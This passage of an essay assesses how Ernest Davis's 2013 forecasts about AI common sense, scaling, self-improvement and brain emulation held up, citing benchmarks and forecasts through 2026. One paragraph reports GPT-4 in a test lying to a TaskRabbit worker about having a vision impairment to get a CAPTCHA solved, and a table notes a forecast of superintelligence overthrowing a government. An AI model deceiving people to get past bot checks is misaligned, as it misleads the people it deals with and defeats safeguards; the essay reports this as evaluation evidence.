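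- It has then moved through 40° − 7.7° = 32.3° of its orbit. A full orbit takes 880 minutes, so this takes 880 × 32.3 ÷ 360 ≈ 79 minutes, and the time is 2:19 PM.
- The Earth turns once in 1,436 minutes. In 79 minutes it turns 360° × 79 ÷ 1,436 ≈ 19.8° eastwards, which puts the satellite over 10° + 19.8° = 29.8° W.

In 2024, o1-preview failed to distinguish crossing the plane from passing over a point at 40° N. The three versions of 2025 made the same mistake. When Davis added the height of the orbit to the question, all three made the opposite mistake, treating the satellite as if it started in the plane. This suggests that their answers depended more on the wording than on any picture of the orbit. However, the phrasing is unusual, and without a test on people, nobody knows how many students would make the same mistakes.

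### The models of late 2026

In their January 2025 essay *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus and Davis argued that common sense had not emerged from training on vast amounts of text, and that systems that generate video had not acquired it either. They cited o1-preview's mistakes about the far side of the Moon and clips from OpenAI's video system Sora that break the laws of physics. They accepted that developers could fix any single error, but wrote that "examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found".

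This argument is hard to refute, because a critic can always look for one more example. But how much effort it takes to find one is informative, and Davis himself reported six months later that it took more. The models he and Marcus discussed are also old now.

The strongest recent evidence on scientific reasoning comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and the ability to run programs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the physicists who set the problems found mistakes in their own solutions.

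Some of the weaker models failed much as Wolfram Alpha had. One problem was set in four-dimensional spacetime, while the relevant published paper dealt with five dimensions. Gemini and GLM used the paper's formulas without adapting them. Astra adapted them correctly, which requires some grasp of what the formulas describe.

Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, and all the problems were well-defined calculations. They wrote that people still have to choose the problems and set the direction of research. Success on hard problems does not guarantee success on easy ones, so Astra could still fail Davis's eclipse question. By Davis's standard it should find the question easy, since he had argued that anyone without the concepts to answer it "certainly cannot understand science". But in 2023 GPT-4 solved some problems that strong students would find challenging, yet failed eclipse questions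 that Davis and Aaronson thought an average high school student should find easy.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* tested a different kind of common sense. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 short inferences, some of which are valid in textbook logic but absurd in conversation. In one example, the premise is "2 + 2 does not equal 5" and the conclusion is "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Models trained to reason at length accepted nearly all inferences of this type, and models without that training often did better. Telling the models to judge by everyday standards helped only partly. But the study covered only open-weight models, such as gpt-oss and Qwen3, which are well behind the best. It also has little bearing on Davis's examples, since preferring formal logic is different from not knowing that milk is opaque.

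Robotics is a more direct test of physical common sense. Until 2025 Davis kept finding that AI was weak at spatial reasoning, but it has since improved sharply. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with impressive results after five attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. They practised each task five times and then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and Astra had perfect scores on the toy piano and abacus tasks. But across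 all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no laundry was in the washing machine at the end of any attempt.

Gripping a wet plate or a shirt is difficult even for a machine that has correctly identified where it belongs, so these failures may have more to do with control than with reasoning. A clearer test of reasoning appears in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 about simulated robot tasks for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. In one task, one model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. Davis had made a similar point with the drawers and cupboards in Julia Child's kitchen.

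On real robots the success rates are lower but rising fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from the robotics company XDOF, which gave a two-armed robot 16 tasks and repeated each 30 times. Some require the sort of everyday physics Davis had in mind, such as pulling on a towel to bring a distant toy within reach, or tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts, whereas GPT-6 Astra had managed 19.6 per cent two months earlier. It was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt, which its predecessors had tried and failed to do 143 times.

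Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) suggests that this jump is part of a wider trend. Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system built specifically for robots.

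## Did his forecast hold, and is a Singularity closer than he thought?

Davis predicted that more computing power, more data and incremental advances would not change AI radically without conceptual breakthroughs. AI has changed radically since 2013 by any ordinary standard. Whether his forecast held therefore depends on whether the methods behind that change, chiefly deep learning, the transformer and reinforcement learning for reasoning, count as conceptual breakthroughs or incremental advances.

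### The methods

Deep learning trains a network made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a simple function of the sum. After each batch of examples, the training program measures the network's error *E* and changes every weight *w* slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*,

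where *η* sets the size of the step. Researchers had used this procedure since the 1980s, and it produced the ImageNet result of 2012, a year before the date on Davis's preprint. Deep learning therefore belongs among what he called "the techniques we currently have", even though he did not discuss it.

The transformer came later. Most earlier language networks read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, in which early words tended to fade. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, let each word draw directly on the others. The network computes three lists of numbers for every word, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. When it updates word *i*, it gives word *j* a weight proportional to

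exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ ÷ √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and then adds up the values using those weights. In Davis's sentence about pouring milk into a cup "until it was full", such a network can combine "it" with "cup" and "full" in a single step. It also processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model attempts a problem many times, and the training program makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This works best when a program can check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to raise a model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, without showing the model worked solutions during this training (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

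### Breakthroughs or scale?

The DeepSeek result is good evidence that new methods mattered, since the network stayed the same size and only its training changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found similar evidence in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

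Evidence for scaling is at least as strong. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters, and it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as computing power *C* grows, roughly in proportion to

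*C*^(−0.05).

Increasing computing power tenfold cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes a millionfold increase. Davis had described small, expensive gains like these. He did not foresee that companies would pay for so many of them, or that together they would produce abilities such as translation and programming.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of better methods and more computing power, using more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, but that growth in computing power contributed more to the overall improvement. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* likewise describes AI progress as largely the result of companies buying more chips, and warns that they cannot keep expanding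 at that rate for much more than a few years.

Davis's recollections favour the view that he was wrong. In his 2022 note on what had surprised him in computing, he listed the triumph of learning from large bodies of data over symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic. He "did not at all anticipate it" and still found it "extremely counterintuitive". But he dated its beginnings to about 1990 and thought it decisive by 2000, long before he wrote the essay. Given that surprise, most later successes had not struck him as huge further surprises. He added that all the recent successes in language and vision depended on the vast amount of information on the web. By this account, AI had advanced mainly by applying an idea he already knew to far more data, which he had thought would not be enough.

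In 2022 Davis denied that the change was radical. Friends had told him that anyone shown GPT-3 or DALL-E 2 in 1990 would have concluded that human-level AI was near. He replied that if he had been shown their failures too, he would have been impressed but would have known there was "a long way to go yet". He conceded that he might be judging partly with hindsight. His argument was reasonable then, but it is much harder to make now that models solve research problems in physics.

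Davis ended the note by suggesting that people might build human-level AI and still learn little of importance about language, science or their own minds. That possibility affects how to read the exception he made for a "conceptual breakthrough". His forecast held if any new method that works far better counts, since the transformer qualifies, but it failed if the breakthrough must be a new understanding of how thought works, since he saw little sign of one.

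A fairer test would give the methods of 2013 the computing power and data of the 2020s. Kaplan and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when they compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of network from 1997 that reads word by word. The LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage as well as the transformers did, but after about 100 words they stopped benefiting from more text. So the old methods would probably have reached a plateau, which the transformer overcame. A full-scale experiment would be very expensive, and nobody has much reason to pay for it.

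Only a success that used plainly old methods could have refuted Davis's forecast. The forecast probably failed anyway, because most of the progress came from the mix of computing power, data and incremental advances that he had doubted. He could reasonably cite the transformer as a conceptual breakthrough, although much of its value lies in letting companies use more chips and more text. If the discovery that scaling works also counted as a conceptual breakthrough, the forecast would be impossible to refute.

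### Science without understanding the world

Davis thought it conceivable but unlikely that machines would reach superintelligence without humanlike vision, language and reasoning. They might, for instance, find an alternative way of doing science that "does not include what we would consider 'real-world understanding'". But he believed that a machine without the concepts to answer his eclipse question could not understand science and would almost certainly be limited in designing technology.

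AI's mathematical results of 2026 look at first like a challenge to this view:

- An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *The Decoder* (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.
- A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up by brute force.
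- OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An expert committee accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

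None of these results requires knowing that milk is opaque or that the Sun rises on the Moon. Davis's essay gave no low estimate of what machines could prove, so the results don't count against it on that point. He wrote that one can "certainly imagine" superintelligent computers discussing abstract concepts without vision, language or real-world reasoning. He was more sceptical about mathematics later, and in April 2025 he and Marcus wrote an article headed "Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated". By July they were writing about DeepMind and OpenAI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

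The proofs are also poor examples of a bypass, because the general-purpose models that now do advanced mathematics are good at language and physics too. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, fits Davis's idea better. It predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. It cannot answer a question about eclipses, or any other question in words. AlphaFold does one part of science very well, but biologists decide which proteins to study and what the shapes mean.

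### A machine that improves itself

Davis mentioned two ways a machine might improve itself. A machine with powerful general intelligence might work out how to see and read, or a less intelligent one might first make itself smarter. He had seen nothing in the machine-learning literature to suggest that anyone was "anywhere close to that, or headed in that direction".

The second half of that statement is now out of date. The most detailed public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, on an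 index that combines many benchmarks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which is some evidence against explaining the past year by scaling alone.

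These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The tasks mostly have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

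Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its own documents. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated research, which the company can meet in two ways. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November 2026, in an amended S-1, the filing required before a company sells shares to the American public. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current models.

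The first condition is much closer to what Davis had in mind, and Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem near it. Even the date of the doubling is uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

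Anthropic has commercial reasons to present itself as close to automating research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the original filing as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the company's business plan. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its estimate supports the general direction of Anthropic's claims.

Whether this leads to Good's intelligence explosion depends on returns to research. Let *I* be all the research done so far on AI software and *A* the efficiency of that software, and suppose that *A* grows in proportion to *I*ʳ. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, the rate of research is proportional to *A*, so

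d*I*/d*t* ∝ *I*ʳ.

Each doubling takes longer than the one before if *r* is below 1, and less time if *r* is above 1, in which case progress keeps accelerating until it meets some limit. METR's result shows that the pace roughly doubled at a company whose staff and computing were also growing. It does not measure *r*, and one doubling could happen in either case.

AI development also still needs people. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers did report "signs of life". The models learned to read, write and program first, and those abilities make them useful to researchers, so this is not the bypass that Davis described.

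### Copying a brain

Davis's judgment that emulating a human brain was "not at all imminent" has held up well. His reason was that neuroscience was not advanced enough, though he thought computing power was perhaps almost sufficient.

An emulation needs to reproduce what each neuron does and how it affects the others. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the whole brain of a fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) uses the fly map to build a simplified simulation. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted neurons that a real fly needs to start feeding.

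The simulation is impressive, but it treats neurons as nearly identical and does not learn. A wiring diagram alone does not show how strong each connection is or how experience changes it. Researchers published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons in 1986, and nearly forty years later they still had no simulation that reproduced all of the worm's behaviour. Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the human brain by 2029, which looks far too early, though his forecasts for AI itself have held up better.

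### People as interpreters

The last route Davis described was a civilisation in which computers treat people as "a kind of seer", laughably slow but mysteriously good at interpreting images. He modelled this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. He also described an experiment in which a person watched satellite pictures of desert at 20 per second while electrodes recorded a spike in brain activity whenever a building appeared. He was not sure he could imagine the full version himself, only that "someone could imagine it".

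People had already begun doing this work in a different way. Workers on Mechanical Turk labelled the ImageNet photographs, and networks trained on those labels learned to recognise the objects on their own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar approach for language models. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. A second model, trained to predict the rankings, could then judge new answers without human help. Labelling transfers some of what people know into the machine, which then needs to consult them less often, whereas Davis imagined machines consulting people indefinitely.

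AI systems have occasionally hired people directly to see for them. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers had helped it, so the test is weak evidence of how independently it could act. But it needed a person to look at a picture, much as Davis had imagined. Models now interpret most images well, so an agent has more reason to hire people for manual work, legal status or access to a place than for their eyesight.

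### Where forecasts stand

Current forecasts concern different events that are easy to confuse. *The Free Press Journal* (October 2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis's view on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Digg (November 2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, covered an estimate by Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, for a less demanding version of AGI.

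The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has published longer arguments. He spoke to Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gave his own view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). *Paul Christiano* (2026) is his interview with the leading safety researcher of that name.

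| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 |
| Hassabis | AGI | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
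| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

AI research has already sped up, at least at Anthropic. Human-level AI in Hassabis's sense is still a forecast, and a Singularity would require research to keep accelerating long after that. Patel's guests disagree mainly about whether it would. Erdil doubts that AI could make, say, ten years of progress in six months with a fixed supply of chips and data, and thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence that it could. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data fairly quickly. Their probabilities differ less than one might expect from their arguments, since a 20 per cent chance before 2029 is high for an event of that size.

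The effects outside the laboratory could also come later. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation matches the overall median in Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013, though the poll set a lower bar by asking about "most human professions". But Erdil thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
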